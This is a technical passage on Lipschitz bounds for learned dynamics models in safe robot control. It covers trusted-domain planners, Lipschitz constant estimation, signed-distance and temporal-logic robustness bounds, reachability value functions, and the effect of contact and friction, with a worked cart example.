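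Knuth and colleagues build a trusted domain D as a union of balls of radius r around training inputs, where each input is a state and a control together. They leave out training points with unusually large errors. Inside D, ε is a worst-case bound on the transition loss for a deterministic system whose state the model predicts directly. The bound gives no guarantee outside D, so the system must stay inside. Because the real next state can be up to ε away from the predicted one, the planner keeps every planned input at least ε inside the boundary of D.

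A planned input meets this condition if it lies within r − ε of a retained training input, which is possible only if r exceeds ε. Every point of D is within r of the data, so ε is at most Lr + e, and it is enough that L is below 1 and

$$r>\frac{e}{1-L}$$

With L = 0.2 and e = 0.1, the radius must exceed 0.125. At r = 0.2, the error bound is 0.14, so the planned inputs must stay within 0.06 of the data. If L is 1 or more, the error bound grows at least as fast as the radius, and the method returns failure.

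Even when the one-step error is bounded, errors can accumulate over a run. Knuth and colleagues prevent this with feedback. At each step, the controller measures the real state and solves for the control that, according to the model, leads exactly to the next planned state. The real system then lands within ε of the plan at every step, however long the run. After 50 moves, the biased cart would be within 1 cm of its plan instead of half a metre away.

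The controller can always solve this equation only if the model is linear in the control for each state, there are at least as many controls as state variables, and the actuators have enough range. Checking the range requires two more Lipschitz constants, one for each part of the learned model. If the three estimates are independent and each is high enough with probability ρ, all three are high enough with probability ρ³, or about 93% for ρ = 0.975. This probability applies to all time steps together, because only the estimation is random. Certified bounds could replace the two estimates for the learned model, but Knuth and colleagues found that LipSDP did not scale to their networks.

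### The trusted domain in simulation

Knuth and colleagues tested the planner on three simulated systems: a two-dimensional system with sinusoidal dynamics, a quadrotor with six state variables and six controls, and a robot arm with seven joints. The baseline planner also grew a tree of random moves until one branch reached the goal, but it had no trusted domain and did not check that a feedback control exists. On the first two systems, they reported the baseline's better result from two models, one of which had more training data. On the arm, the baseline used a single model trained on slightly more data. The table gives the largest distance between plan and execution under feedback.

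| System | Estimated L | Bound ε | Trusted domain, worst run | Baseline, average run | Baseline, worst run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two-dimensional system | 0.118 | 0.215 | 0.199 | 8.7 | 15.2 |
| Quadrotor | 0.216 | 0.134 | about 0.01 | 10.6 | 153 |
| Robot arm | 0.088 | 0.111 | 0.038 | 0.09 | 1.27 |

No run exceeded its bound. In a further test with obstacles, all 500 quadrotor plans and all 20 arm plans finished without a collision, while the baseline's example plans hit a box and a table. The arm's collision check sampled random configurations within ε of the plan, so it could not guarantee safety even with correct constants.

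The worst error was 93% of the bound on the two-dimensional system and 96% in the arm's obstacle test. The bound is therefore fairly tight, but a modest underestimate of L could have made it fail. Some estimates also relied on little data. For the arm's tracking test, Knuth and colleagues estimated L from 275 points, which form at most 137 pairs without reusing a point, while the theorem they rely on concerns maxima over infinitely many pairs. The runs support the estimates only in the regions the planner visited.

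The method also cannot be used on many machines. A normal quadrotor has four motors and at least six state variables to control, so it has too few controls for the feedback law. Feedback matters because a value-difference bound based on ε alone is loose. At γ = 0.99 and K_V = 100, a transition loss of 0.134 allows a value error of more than 1,300.

Srinivasan, Leeman and Chou (2026), in *Safety Beyond the Training Data*, object that trusted-domain planners need dense data, whereas robots often have to leave the region where data exist. They replace the Lipschitz bound with weighted conformal prediction, which takes a high quantile of the errors measured on held-out data and gives nearby data more weight. The guarantee holds for finite samples, but its coverage shrinks by a term that depends on how much the error distribution differs between the held-out points and the new one. This term is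 generally unknown because nobody has measured the error at the new point. The weighting relies on the assumption that model error changes smoothly, so the method still needs some limit on how much the error can change between samples.

### When the data are noisy

Noise can make the steepest slope between samples too large. If an engineer repeats the same input and gets two different outputs, the slope between them divides a nonzero difference by zero. Knuth and colleagues give this as the reason their estimate may be unbounded for random systems.

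Inputs that are merely close cause the same problem. Suppose the cart's measured next position is off by up to 1 mm. Among 1,000 random positions on the 10 m track, the closest two are typically about 10 micrometres apart, so noise alone can produce a slope of 200. With 10,000 positions, the closest pair is about a hundred times closer and the slope can reach 20,000, so collecting more data makes the estimate worse.

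If the noise has a known limit, it can be subtracted. *Data-Driven Model Invalidation for Unknown Lipschitz Continuous Systems via Abstraction* (2020) uses the estimate

$$\hat L=\max\left\{0,\;\max_{j\neq k}\frac{|y_j-y_k|-2\varepsilon_y}{\|x_j-x_k\|+2\varepsilon_x}\right\}$$

where ε_y and ε_x limit the errors in outputs and inputs. By the triangle inequality, this never exceeds the true constant if the limits are correct. *Lipschitz Interpolation* (2023) describes a closely related estimate, LACKI, as the smallest constant consistent with the data. The correction depends on the noise limit, though. Huang (2023), in *On the Theory of Lipschitz Continuous Machine Learning*, notes that the estimate grows without limit as data accumulate if the assumed noise limit is too small, and converges to a value below the true constant if it is too large.

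*Data-Driven Model Invalidation* also gives a finite-sample guarantee, which needs at least (1/ε)ln(1/δ) samples. For ε = 1% and δ = 5%, this is only 300 samples, regardless of dimension. They give 95% confidence that fewer than 1% of randomly drawn samples violate the estimated limit. But a Lipschitz constant has to hold for every pair, and the ridge, which covers 0.1% of the track, could easily be among the exceptions.

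In *Safe Approximate Dynamic Programming Via Kernelized Lipschitz Estimation*, Chakrabarty, Jha and colleagues (2019) use all the measured slopes instead of only the steepest. They place a small smooth curve, the kernel, on each slope and add the curves up to estimate the density of slopes. Their estimate of the constant is the largest slope at which this density is still above a small cut-off β. It can exceed the steepest measured slope because the curves spread beyond that slope.

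On five one-dimensional test functions with 100 or 500 noiseless data points, this method overestimated the constant every time, by 0.5% to 15% on average. Overestimating is safe for Chakrabarty and colleagues, who use the constant to design a stabilizing controller before any learning starts, because a controller that tolerates a larger constant also tolerates the true one.

The method has no separate correction for noise, but the cut-off removes isolated outliers. With 100 data points and a kernel width of 0.05, one extreme slope adds less than 0.002 to the density, so a cut-off of 0.01 removes it. That is useful if the slope comes from a faulty reading, but the method would also discard a real steep slope if only one pair of points sampled the ridge. Chakrabarty and colleagues rule out this second case by assuming that the data cover the region where the function is steepest and that the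 function is twice differentiable.

If the system itself is random, the Lipschitz constant bounds how fast the distribution of the next state changes with the current state. Zhang and Soudjani (2025), in *Non-parametric Formal Synthesis of Unknown Stochastic Systems*, use kernels to estimate the density of the next state, then estimate the Lipschitz constant of that density. They don't need to know the type of noise or assume that it is added to a deterministic function. The constant grows as the noise shrinks. For Gaussian noise on the cart, it is about 24 per square metre at a standard deviation of 10 cm and about 2,400 at 1 cm. The convergence guarantee is again asymptotic, with an error that shrinks like n^(−1/(3+d)) for n samples and d state variables.

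### How many samples are enough

Huang, Roberts and Calliess (2023), in *On the Sample Complexity of Lipschitz Constant Estimation*, prove how many samples any method needs. They consider functions on a cube with sides of length M, whose second derivatives are at most K. Without noise, a method that estimates every such function's constant to within ε needs at least

$$n\ge\left(\frac{MK}{20\,\varepsilon}\right)^{d}$$

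samples for d inputs, with distances measured in the Euclidean norm. The bound applies even to methods that choose each input after seeing the previous results. For the cart, with M = 10, K = 2 and ε = 0.01, it gives 100 samples, and the evenly spaced grid of 1,001 is enough. *Global optimization of Lipschitz functions* (2017) had already shown that estimating the constant gets harder with dimension whatever the function is.

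With Gaussian noise, the number of samples grows roughly like 1/ε^(d+4). Chakrabarty and colleagues also show that, for slopes between uniformly random points, the number of samples that suffices to find a slope close to the true constant grows like 1/δ^(2d−1), where δ is the allowed shortfall. The table keeps the cart's values of M, K and ε and changes only the number of inputs.

| Inputs | Samples needed without noise | More data to halve the error, no noise | More data to halve the error, Gaussian noise | More data that suffices for slopes between random points |
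|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 2 times | 32 times | 2 times |
| 2 | 10,000 | 4 times | 64 times | 8 times |
| 6 | 10¹² | 64 times | 1,024 times | 2,048 times |
| 12 | 10²⁴ | 4,096 times | 65,536 times | 8.4 million times |

Knuth and colleagues estimated the constant for a quadrotor with 12 inputs from a million samples. This is consistent with the table because the minimum number of samples depends on how strongly the function curves. If the slope of the model's error can change by less than 20ε across the domain, the lower bound falls below one sample. But Knuth and colleagues assume no limit on the curvature of the error, so an engineer can't tell from their method whether a million samples is enough.

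Huang and colleagues also propose an estimator, LCLS, that attains the optimal rates. It divides the input space into small cubes, fits a linear regression in each, and returns the steepest fitted slope. Its running time is linear in the number of samples, while comparing all pairs takes quadratic time. In Huang's experiments on functions of one to three variables, slope-based estimators needed somewhat fewer samples, and LCLS needed less computing time.

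If K is known, adding LCLS's maximum error to its estimate gives an upper bound that holds with a chosen probability for a finite sample. Guarantees require this kind of bound, but the general version is very conservative. For the cart with a noise standard deviation of 1 mm, Huang's conditions for an error of at most 0.1 with 95% confidence require more than 10 trillion samples. Huang did not optimize the constants in these conditions, and the version for Gaussian noise has a better rate.

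## Safety as a yes-or-no property and signed distance as its substitute

A ridge in the floor makes the Lipschitz constant of the cart's dynamics hard to estimate, whereas the indicator function of an unsafe set, which is 1 inside the set and 0 outside, has no Lipschitz constant. A failure probability is the average of this function, so the Kantorovich distance alone can't bound the error in that probability.

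The carts at 9.995 m and 10.005 m from the discussion of duality are 1 cm apart, but their failure probabilities are 0 and 1. If the model predicts 8 m, however, an error of 1 cm is harmless. A useful bound therefore has to include the cart's predicted distance from the edge.

### A ramp in place of the jump

The signed distance g measures this. It is the distance from a state to the boundary of the unsafe set, positive outside the set and negative inside it. For the cart, g = 10 − x.

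In Euclidean space, the signed distance g is 1-Lipschitz. If two points are both outside the unsafe set, one way to reach the set from the first is to go through the second, so their distances to the set differ by at most the distance between them. The same argument works if both points are inside. If one is inside and the other outside, the straight line between them crosses the boundary, so it is at least as long as the sum of their distances to the boundary, which equals the difference in g because g has opposite signs on the two sides.

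Now choose a margin ε and replace the indicator with a ramp that equals 1 where g ≤ 0, falls in a straight line to 0 at g = ε, and stays at 0 beyond. Its slope is at most 1/ε, so it is 1/ε-Lipschitz. The ramp is never below the indicator of g ≤ 0 and never above the indicator of g < ε. Duality applies to the ramp, which gives

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(g\le 0)\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{real}}[\text{ramp}]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{\text{model}}[\text{ramp}]+\frac{W}{\varepsilon}\;\le\;\Pr_{\text{model}}(g<\varepsilon)+\frac{W}{\varepsilon}$$

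*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2019) uses the middle step for Lipschitz loss functions in general, to bound the largest average loss under any distribution near a nominal one.

Suppose the margin ε is 0.1 m and the model gives a 2% chance that the cart ends less than that distance from the edge. If W is 0.0001 m (a tenth of a millimetre), the last term is 0.001 and the real chance of going over is at most 2.1%. If W is 0.01 m, the last term is 0.1 and the bound rises to 12%. Reducing that term to 0.001 would then take a margin of 10 m, which is the length of the whole track.

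### Choosing the margin

A wide margin reduces W/ε but counts more of the model's harmless outcomes as failures, for example when the model is equally likely to put the cart anywhere on the 10 m track.

| Margin ε | Model's probability of g < ε | Bound for W = 0.1 mm | Bound for W = 1 cm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 cm | 0.001 | 0.011 | none |
| 3 cm | 0.003 | 0.006 | 0.34 |
| 10 cm | 0.01 | 0.011 | 0.11 |
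| 30 cm | 0.03 | 0.03 | 0.063 |
| 1 m | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.11 |

If the model's probability of being within ε of the edge is ρε, the best margin ε is √(W/ρ) and the bound is 2√(ρW). A model that is 100 times more accurate therefore makes the bound only 10 times smaller. The inequality holds for every ε, so an engineer may choose ε after looking at the model. But if the model's probabilities come from simulated runs, the engineer should use one set of runs to choose ε and another to estimate the probability.

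Some of the looseness comes from the last step of the derivation, which counts every outcome within ε as a failure. Averaging the ramp itself over the model's distribution instead lowers the best bound for W = 1 cm from 0.063 to 0.045, which is the best possible from W alone. *Quantifying Distributional Model Risk via Optimal Transport* (2016) shows that, under a continuity condition, the largest failure probability within a given Kantorovich distance of the model equals the model's probability of a suitably enlarged unsafe set, here enlarged by 45 cm. The worst real distribution moves all the probability that the model puts in the last 45 cm to just over the edge, which takes exactly 1 cm of average movement.

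The term W/ε is there because W is an average over outcomes. A W of 1 cm is compatible with a 1% chance of being wrong by a full metre. If every real outcome lies within Δ of its predicted counterpart, the real cart can only be over the edge when the predicted one is within Δ of it, so

$$\Pr_{\text{real}}(g\le 0)\le\Pr_{\text{model}}(g\le\Delta)$$

and the margin is all that is needed. The biased cart is never more than 1 cm from its prediction, so any prediction short of 9.99 m is certainly safe, whereas the ramp with ε = 0.1 still allows a 10% chance of failure. The worst-case error bound of Knuth and colleagues is of this stronger kind. The global transition loss is a worst case over states and actions, but for random systems it is still an average over outcomes.

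### Whole runs

Safety usually concerns a whole run, which fails if g reaches 0 at any step. The real system and the model can be compared by simulating them side by side with their random outcomes coupled. If the real run fails while the model's run always stays at least ε from the unsafe set, the two runs must be at least ε apart at some step. The real failure probability is therefore at most the probability that the model's run comes within ε of the unsafe set, plus the probability that the gap between the runs ever reaches ε.

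Suppose the one-step error is at most W in every state, and the dynamics with the policy included have a Lipschitz constant of 1. The gap then grows by at most W per step on average. Add to it W times the number of steps left. This sum starts at TW for a run of T steps and never increases on average. For a nonnegative quantity of this kind, the chance of ever reaching ε is at most its starting value divided by ε, a result known as Ville's inequality. So

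$$\Pr_{\text{real}}\Big(\min_{t\le T} g_t\le 0\Big)\;\le\;\Pr_{\text{model}}\Big(\min_{t\le T} g_t<\varepsilon\Big)+\frac{TW}{\varepsilon}$$

With 50 steps and ε = 0.1, the last term is 0.05 for W = 0.0001, but it is 5 for W = 0.01, which makes the bound useless. If the Lipschitz constant is above 1, the n-step error bound of Asadi and colleagues replaces TW. For a constant of 1.1, that bound is about 1,164W after 50 steps, so dividing by ε gives a term above 1 even for W = 0.0001.

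Without a discount, the bound TW grows with the length of the run. If we weight a failure at step t by γ^t, the bound becomes γW/(1 − γ) for a run of any length, which is 99W at γ = 0.99. But this bound applies to a discounted measure of failure, in which a failure at step 200 counts as only 0.13 of a failure.

If the dynamics contract with a Lipschitz constant of 0.9, the average gap at any given step is at most 10W. The probability that the gap reaches ε at some point still grows with the number of steps, because each step brings another chance of a rare large error. *Symbolic control of stochastic systems via approximately bisimilar finite abstractions* (2013) bounds the probability that a real run and its finite abstraction differ by more than a set amount at any point in N steps. When that amount is large enough, the bound has the form 1 − e^(−cN), which tends to 1 as N grows.

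This is why guarantees for abstractions of random systems often cover only a fixed horizon. *Automated Verification and Synthesis of Stochastic Hybrid Systems* (2021) describes the standard tool, a stochastic simulation function, which measures the gap between a real state and its abstract counterpart and limits how fast that gap grows on average. According to *Data-Driven Formal Methods for Complex Dynamical Systems*, one version of the resulting guarantee doesn't require the gap to shrink, but it holds only over a finite horizon.

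For worst-case errors, we again need only a margin, set to the n-step error bound. For the cart's 50 moves, that margin is half a metre. The model's run ends exactly half a metre from the cliff, no farther, so it doesn't count as safe.

### Scoring a run against a specification

Many specifications ask for more than avoiding a set. An engineer may want the cart to reach 9 m within 50 steps and never reach 10 m. Signal temporal logic expresses such requirements by combining conditions on the state with words such as "and", "always", "eventually" and "until". Fainekos and Pappas (2009), in *Robustness of Temporal Logic Specifications for Continuous-Time Signals*, replaced the yes-or-no verdict with a score, the robustness semantics, for a closely related logic. Donzé and Maler (2010), in *Robust Satisfaction of Temporal Logic over Real-Valued Signals*, restated it for signal temporal logic.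 The rules are:

- A condition of the form f(s) ≥ 0 scores f(s), for example the signed distance.
- "Not" changes the sign.
- "And" takes the smaller score, and "or" takes the larger.
- "Always" takes the lowest score over the time interval, and "eventually" takes the highest.
- "A until B" takes, for each permitted time, the smaller of B's score then and A's lowest score before then, and returns the highest of these results.

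For the cart, the score is the smaller of two numbers: the highest value of x − 9 and the lowest value of 10 − x. The model's run ends at 9.5 m and scores 0.5, while the real run ends at 10 m and scores 0.

A positive score means the run satisfies the formula, and a negative one means it doesn't. Fainekos and Pappas point out that a score of exactly 0 could mean either, because the distance to a boundary doesn't show whether the boundary belongs to the set.

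The score changes slowly because minimum and maximum preserve Lipschitz constants. Suppose two lists of numbers a₁, a₂, … and b₁, b₂, … differ by at most δ in every position, and let b_j be the smallest b. Then

$$\min_i a_i\le a_j\le b_j+\delta=\min_i b_i+\delta$$

and swapping the lists gives the reverse inequality, so the two minima differ by at most δ. For maxima, apply the same argument to the negated numbers. Changing a sign doesn't change distances either. If no state in one run is more than δ from the state at the same time in the other, the signed distances differ by at most δ, and so does every score built from them. The score is therefore 1-Lipschitz in the largest deviation between runs. The cart's deviation was 0.5, and so was the drop in its score. The bound for whole runs then holds for any formula about T steps, with the score in place of the lowest signed distance.

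How much deviation a score tolerates depends on how the basic conditions are scored. Donzé and Maler allow any function f and measure deviations in the values of f, not in the state. If f is the distance to the edge in millimetres, a score of 500 tolerates a deviation of half a metre, not 500 metres. Under the discrete metric, even signed distance can have a Lipschitz constant of 2, because it may be 1 on one side of the boundary and −1 on the other, while the points are only 1 apart. Fainekos and Pappas avoid this problem by proving, for any metric, that every run whose distance from the original run is less than the size of the score has the same verdict.

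The score can understate how far a signal can move before it violates the formula. In an example by Fainekos and Pappas, a signal stays at 0 and must at every moment lie in at least one of two ranges, −1 to 2 or −2 to 1. It could move by almost 2 in either direction without violating the formula, but its score is 1. If the two ranges are instead "0 or more" and "0 or less", no signal can violate the formula, yet the same signal's score is 0. The score is exact when a signal satisfies a formula built only from "and" and "always", such as "never enter the unsafe set".

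A score computed at sampled times also misses what happens between them. Fainekos and Pappas address this by bounding how far the signal can move between samples. If a cart never exceeds 1 m/s and a sensor reads its position every 0.1 s, the cart is always within 5 cm of one of the two nearest readings, so if its safety score is above 0.05 m at every reading, it is also safe between readings.

### Average score and probability of success

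An average score transfers easily from a model to the real system, because the two averages differ by at most the largest deviation between their runs, averaged over runs. This bound needs no margin and no division by ε. But an average score isn't a probability of success. Suppose policy A scores 5 in nine runs out of ten and −1 in the tenth, while policy B always scores 0.1. A learner that maximizes the average score would choose A, which averages 4.4, even though A fails 10% of the time and B never fails.

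If no run can score above M, an average score of m does imply a success probability of at least m/M. With M = 5, the lower bound is 88% for policy A, close to the true 90%, but only 2% for policy B.

A success probability also ignores the margin of success, so a run that clears the edge by a millimetre counts as much as one that clears it by a metre. *Risk of Stochastic Systems for Temporal Logic Specifications* (2022) therefore treats the score as a random variable and applies risk measures to it. In an example from *STL Robustness Risk over Discrete-Time Stochastic Processes* (2021), a value-at-risk of −1 means that, with 95% probability, the run's distance from violating the formula is greater than 1.

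This kind of statement suits a transfer bound because it supplies both a margin and a probability. If it holds in the model with distances in metres, we can take ε = 1. For 50 steps and W = 0.0001, the real failure probability is at most 0.05 + 0.005 = 0.055. For W = 0.01, the bound is 0.55.

### A fast cart near the cliff

The signed distance of a single state doesn't account for the system's motion. Suppose the cart moves at speed v and can brake at 2 m/s². At 9 m and 5 m/s, its signed distance is 1 m, but it needs v²/4 = 6.25 m to stop, so it will cross the boundary even if it brakes immediately. At 9 m, it is safe only at speeds below 2 m/s.

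Reachability analysis, which computes the states from which a system can still avoid or reach a given set, scores a state by the lowest signed distance along the best possible run from it. In *CrossSafe* (2026), which builds safety filters this way, the score satisfies

$$V(s)=\min\big\{g(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

where f gives the next state. A robust version, described in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026), lets a disturbance work against the controller. For the cart moving forward, V = 10 − x − v²/4, which is −5.25 at 9 m and 5 m/s.

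V can be steeper than g. Its slope in the speed is v/2, so with speeds up to 5 m/s its constant is about 2.7 (with metres and metres per second weighted equally), and with no speed limit it has no Lipschitz constant. *CrossSafe* assumes that g is Lipschitz, but this alone doesn't make V Lipschitz. Repeating the value-iteration argument from earlier with a minimum instead of a sum gives

$$K_{n+1}=\max\{K_g,\;K_P K_n\}$$

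If K_P is at most 1, V is Lipschitz with the same constant as g, even without discounting. If K_P is above 1, the Lipschitz constants can grow with each iteration, and V may be discontinuous.

In *Certifiable Reachability Learning Using a New Lipschitz Continuous Value Function*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2024) give an example where the score jumps in a task that combines reaching a target with avoiding a set. The state x becomes 1.01x + 0.01(u + d) at each step, where the control u is between −1 and 1 and the disturbance d is between −0.5 and 0.5. The system must get below −1 without falling to −2. The controller succeeds from just below 0.5, with a score of about 0.5, but at 0.5 the disturbance can hold the system in place forever, and the score is −1.5.

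### Discounted safety values

The equation for V has another defect. Akametalu, Ghosh and colleagues (2018), in *A Minimum Discounted Reward Hamilton-Jacobi Formulation for Computing Reachable Sets*, note that it has many solutions. If g is never below −10, then V = −1,000 everywhere satisfies it too, so a learning algorithm that starts badly may never recover. Fisac, Lugovoy and colleagues (2019), in *Bridging hamilton-jacobi safety analysis and reinforcement learning*, fixed this with a discount:

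$$V(s)=(1-\gamma)\,g(s)+\gamma\min\big\{g(s),\;\max_a V(f(s,a))\big\}$$

This equation has exactly one solution, which reinforcement learning can approximate from samples. *λ-Reachability* (2026) interprets γ as the probability that the episode continues, and the solution converges to the undiscounted score as γ approaches 1. The solution is Lipschitz with constant K_g if K_P is at most 1, and with constant K_g(1 − γ)/(1 − γK_P) if K_P is between 1 and 1/γ.

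The discount changes what the sign of V means. Suppose a cart without brakes starts at 0 and rolls 20 cm per step towards the cliff. It will go over, but at γ = 0.9 its discounted score is about 8.2, because the first few steps dominate it. *Formalizing the Relationship between Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the discount as inserted ad hoc.

Akametalu and colleagues discount differently, by shrinking the difference between g and its upper limit L at a rate λ. Their score is also never below the undiscounted one, but they bound how far above it can be. A state is safe if its score exceeds L(1 − e^(−λτ)), where τ is an upper bound on the time the best run takes to reach its lowest value of g. With L = 10 m, λ = 0.1 per second and τ = 2 s, the score has to exceed 1.8 m. A smaller λ lowers this threshold but also weakens the discount that made learning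 possible.

For tasks that end at a target, Li and colleagues keep the sign exact by multiplying each distance by γ^t, which is always positive. They prove that if γK_P is below 1, the score is Lipschitz, with a constant equal to the larger of the Lipschitz constants of the target and safety distances. There is no factor of 1/(1 − γ), because a minimum takes its value from a single moment instead of adding up all of them. For a cart with K_P = 1 and γ = 0.99, this constant is 1, compared with 100 for the parking reward. In continuous time, *Solving Reach- and Stabilize-Avoid Problems Using Discounted Reachability* (2025) requires the discount rate to exceed the Lipschitz constant of the equations of motion. This is stricter than it looks, since for the upright pendulum that constant is at least 17.3 per second in the usual units, although deviations grow at only about 4.2 per second.

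The smooth score is close to zero near the old jump. In Li and colleagues' example with γ = 0.99, the score at x = 0.49 is correctly positive but only about 0.002, because the system takes more than 500 steps to get away from 0.5. A one-step model error of Δ can shift such a score by up to γΔ/(1 − γ), which is 0.0099 for Δ = 0.0001, so a very accurate model could still give the wrong sign there. Li and colleagues base their guarantee on certifying sets of states afterwards, not on the sign of the learned score. One of their methods uses the Lipschitz constant of the dynamics. They tested the approach on a racing drone in a problem with 12 state variables.

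*Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function* (2026) proposes another operator that keeps the original reachable set and still has a unique solution. The operator removes the distortion from discounting but not the error from a learned model.

### Noise that removes the jump

Noise can make the failure probability Lipschitz without any margin. Suppose the cart's next position is m plus Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ, where m is the position it would reach without noise. The probability of ending past the edge is Φ((m − 10)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. Its slope is the normal density, which is highest at the edge:

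$$\frac{d}{dm}\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{m-10}{\sigma}\right)=\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-(m-10)^2/2\sigma^2}\;\le\;\frac{1}{\sigma\sqrt{2\pi}}$$

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ = 10 cm, the failure probability has a Lipschitz constant of about 4 per metre, so a model error of 1 cm changes it by at most 0.04. This limit rises to 0.4 for σ = 1 cm and exceeds 1 for σ = 1 mm. If the noise is equally strong in all directions, the same constant holds for an unsafe set of any shape in any number of dimensions, because the constant times the model error bounds the total variation distance between the true and modelled Gaussians. The effect is much smaller away from the edge of the unsafe set. At 30 cm from the edge, with σ = 10 cm, an error of 1 cm changes the probability by about 0.0004.

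Grover and colleagues, whose algorithm assumes that the probability of reaching a target is Lipschitz, acknowledge that standard systems usually violate this assumption. It does hold with a known constant when, for example, the noise is Gaussian with known standard deviation σ. The chance of surviving the rest of a run is then an average, over possible next states, of numbers between 0 and 1, so it is Lipschitz with constant K_P/(σ√(2π)), however long the run. Using a wrong model for T steps changes this chance by at most TΔ/(σ√(2π)), where Δ is the largest error in m. This bound doesn't depend on K_P, because the real and predicted next states are compared from the same starting state at every step. For 50 steps and σ = 10 cm, the bound is 0.02 for Δ = 0.1 mm and 2 for Δ = 1 cm.

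As with the smoothed value functions of Harder and Peitz, the noise must actually act on the system, where it can itself cause failures. A cart that aims for a point 10 cm from the edge with σ = 10 cm goes over 16% of the time. For runs of several steps, the noise must also affect every state variable in which the model can be wrong. If it disturbs the cart's position but not its speed, two predicted distributions with slightly different speeds don't overlap, so their total variation distance is 1.

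## Contact, impact and friction

Engineers can remove a jump from a safety label by defining the label with signed distance, but contact can put a jump into the motion itself. Two nearly identical states then lead to very different next states, so the Lipschitz constant K_P becomes infinite or very large and the condition γK_P < 1 fails.

### Jumps and steep slopes

A ball dropped from 1 m reaches a hard floor at 4.43 m/s. If it loses no energy, its velocity switches instantly from 4.43 m/s downwards to 4.43 m/s upwards. If a second ball is dropped at the same moment from a micrometre higher, their velocities differ by 8.86 m/s when the lower ball has bounced and the upper one hasn't. The difference is just as large for any smaller gap, so the velocity at the moment of impact is a discontinuous function of the drop height. But with a micrometre gap the difference lasts only about a quarter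 of a microsecond, and once both balls have bounced their velocities are nearly equal again.

If two beads fall a micrometre apart, one on each side of a table's edge, one lands on the table and the other on the floor 75 cm below. This difference remains however close together the beads start, as long as they fall on opposite sides of the edge.

*Fundamental Challenges in Deep Learning for Stiff Contact Dynamics* (Parmar, Halm and Posa, 2021) describes a block that touches the ground with one corner and tips left or right depending on which side of the corner its centre of mass is on. The map from one state to the next has a steep but finite slope. For a 10 cm cube balanced on an edge that doesn't slip, a small tilt grows by about 11% every 10 ms, which exceeds the 1% allowed when γ = 0.99. Only the face the cube finally lands on changes discontinuously with the initial tilt.

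A grazing impact is one in which an object touches a wall at zero speed. Suppose a mass on a spring swings towards a wall and slows down at a rate a near its turning point. If it would have overshot the wall by a distance H, it hits the wall at speed √(2aH) and leaves at ε times that speed, where ε is the coefficient of restitution. Compared with the motion without a wall, the impact changes the velocity by

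$$\Delta v=(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt{2aH},\qquad \frac{d\,\Delta v}{dH}=(1+\varepsilon)\sqrt{\frac{a}{2H}}$$

With a = 1 m/s² and ε = 0.8, the slope is about 40 per second at an overshoot H of 1 mm and about 1,270 per second at 1 μm. The slope grows without bound as H goes to zero, but there is no jump because the change in velocity goes to zero too. The motion is Hölder continuous with exponent 1/2, like √x.

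Goodman and Simpson (2026), in *Grazing bifurcations of linear impact oscillators in the zero damping limit*, study a mass that a periodic force drives towards a wall. When the force becomes just strong enough for the mass to graze the wall, the new periodic motions with impacts are usually unstable, and can be stable only at particular ratios between the driving frequency and the natural frequency. In simulations without damping, lowering the driving frequency slightly from most of these resonances gave a stable rhythm, while raising it gave apparent chaos. A learned model with a small error in frequency could therefore predict the wrong kind of motion. Simpson and Ghosh (2026), in *Resonant grazing bifurcations revisited*, study the exceptions, in which the square-root term vanishes after some number of cycles.

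Whether a graze causes a discontinuity also depends on when we record the state. At fixed times, the state near a graze varies continuously with the initial state. If we record only the impacts, the map from one impact to the next is discontinuous, because one orbit can touch the wall gently while a nearby one misses it and hits it later, as *Chaotic, regular and unbounded behaviour in the elastic impact oscillator* points out.

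A sliding block's velocity update is Lipschitz even though the friction force jumps when the velocity changes sign. Over a time step Δt, friction reduces the block's speed by μgΔt, where μ is the friction coefficient and g is gravitational acceleration, or stops the block if it was moving slower than that. This never increases the difference between two starting velocities, so the update is 1-Lipschitz.

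Motion can change discontinuously with the applied force when static friction is stronger than sliding friction. Suppose the coefficients are 0.5 and 0.4, and two identical blocks are pushed with constant forces, one just below the threshold for sliding and the other just above it. The first stays still, while the second accelerates at 0.98 m/s² and moves 49 cm in the first second. If the coefficients were equal, the acceleration would rise gradually from zero as the force passed the threshold. Suh, Pang and Tedrake (2021), in *Bundled Gradients through Contact via Randomized Smoothing*, note that two common ways of simulating contact, stiff springs and inelastic time-stepping, give continuous motion apart from this drop in friction. They add that the direction of the contact force can also jump if objects have corners.

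| Event, with rigid bodies and fixed sampling times | Jump or slope | How long the difference lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Ball hits a floor | Jump in velocity | Until both balls have bounced |
| Bead falls past a table edge | Jump in position | Permanently |
| Cube balances on an edge | Finite slope that grows with time | Permanently, if it lands on different faces |
| Mass grazes a wall | No jump, but unlimited slope | Depends on damping and driving frequency |
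| Block slides, equal friction coefficients | Velocity update is 1-Lipschitz | Shrinks |
| Block starts to slide, static friction stronger | Jump in acceleration | Grows while the push continues |

### A ball that deforms

Real balls and floors deform, so a real impact takes time. We can model the contact as a spring with stiffness k under a ball of mass m. Suppose the ball arrives at speed u, and ignore gravity during the short contact. If it touches the spring at time t₁, its velocity is

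$$v(t)=-u\cos\big(\omega(t-t_1)\big),\qquad \omega=\sqrt{k/m}$$

until it leaves the spring after a time π/ω. Starting the ball higher by a distance d delays the contact by d/u. The velocity at time t then changes by about ω sin(ω(t − t₁)) · d. The speed u cancels, so the slope of velocity with respect to initial height reaches √(k/m) however gently the ball lands.

For k/m = 10,000 per second squared, the slope is 100 per second and the contact lasts 31 ms. For k/m = 1,000,000, the slope is 1,000 per second and the contact lasts 3.1 ms. The jump is now a steep slope, but K_P can still be about 100 or 1,000 with height in metres and velocity in metres per second. The limit on K_P for γ = 0.99 is 1.0101.

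Changing the units helps only partly. If we divide velocity differences by ω, the spring only rotates the state during contact, so K_P is 1. But free flight turns velocity differences into height differences, and with this weighting a 10 ms step of flight stretches distances by up to 1.6 times for the softer spring and 10 times for the stiffer one. For 10 ms steps and γ = 0.99, even the best weighting of height against velocity satisfies the condition only if k/m is below about 8, which is so soft that a ball resting on the spring sinks 1.2 m under its own weight.

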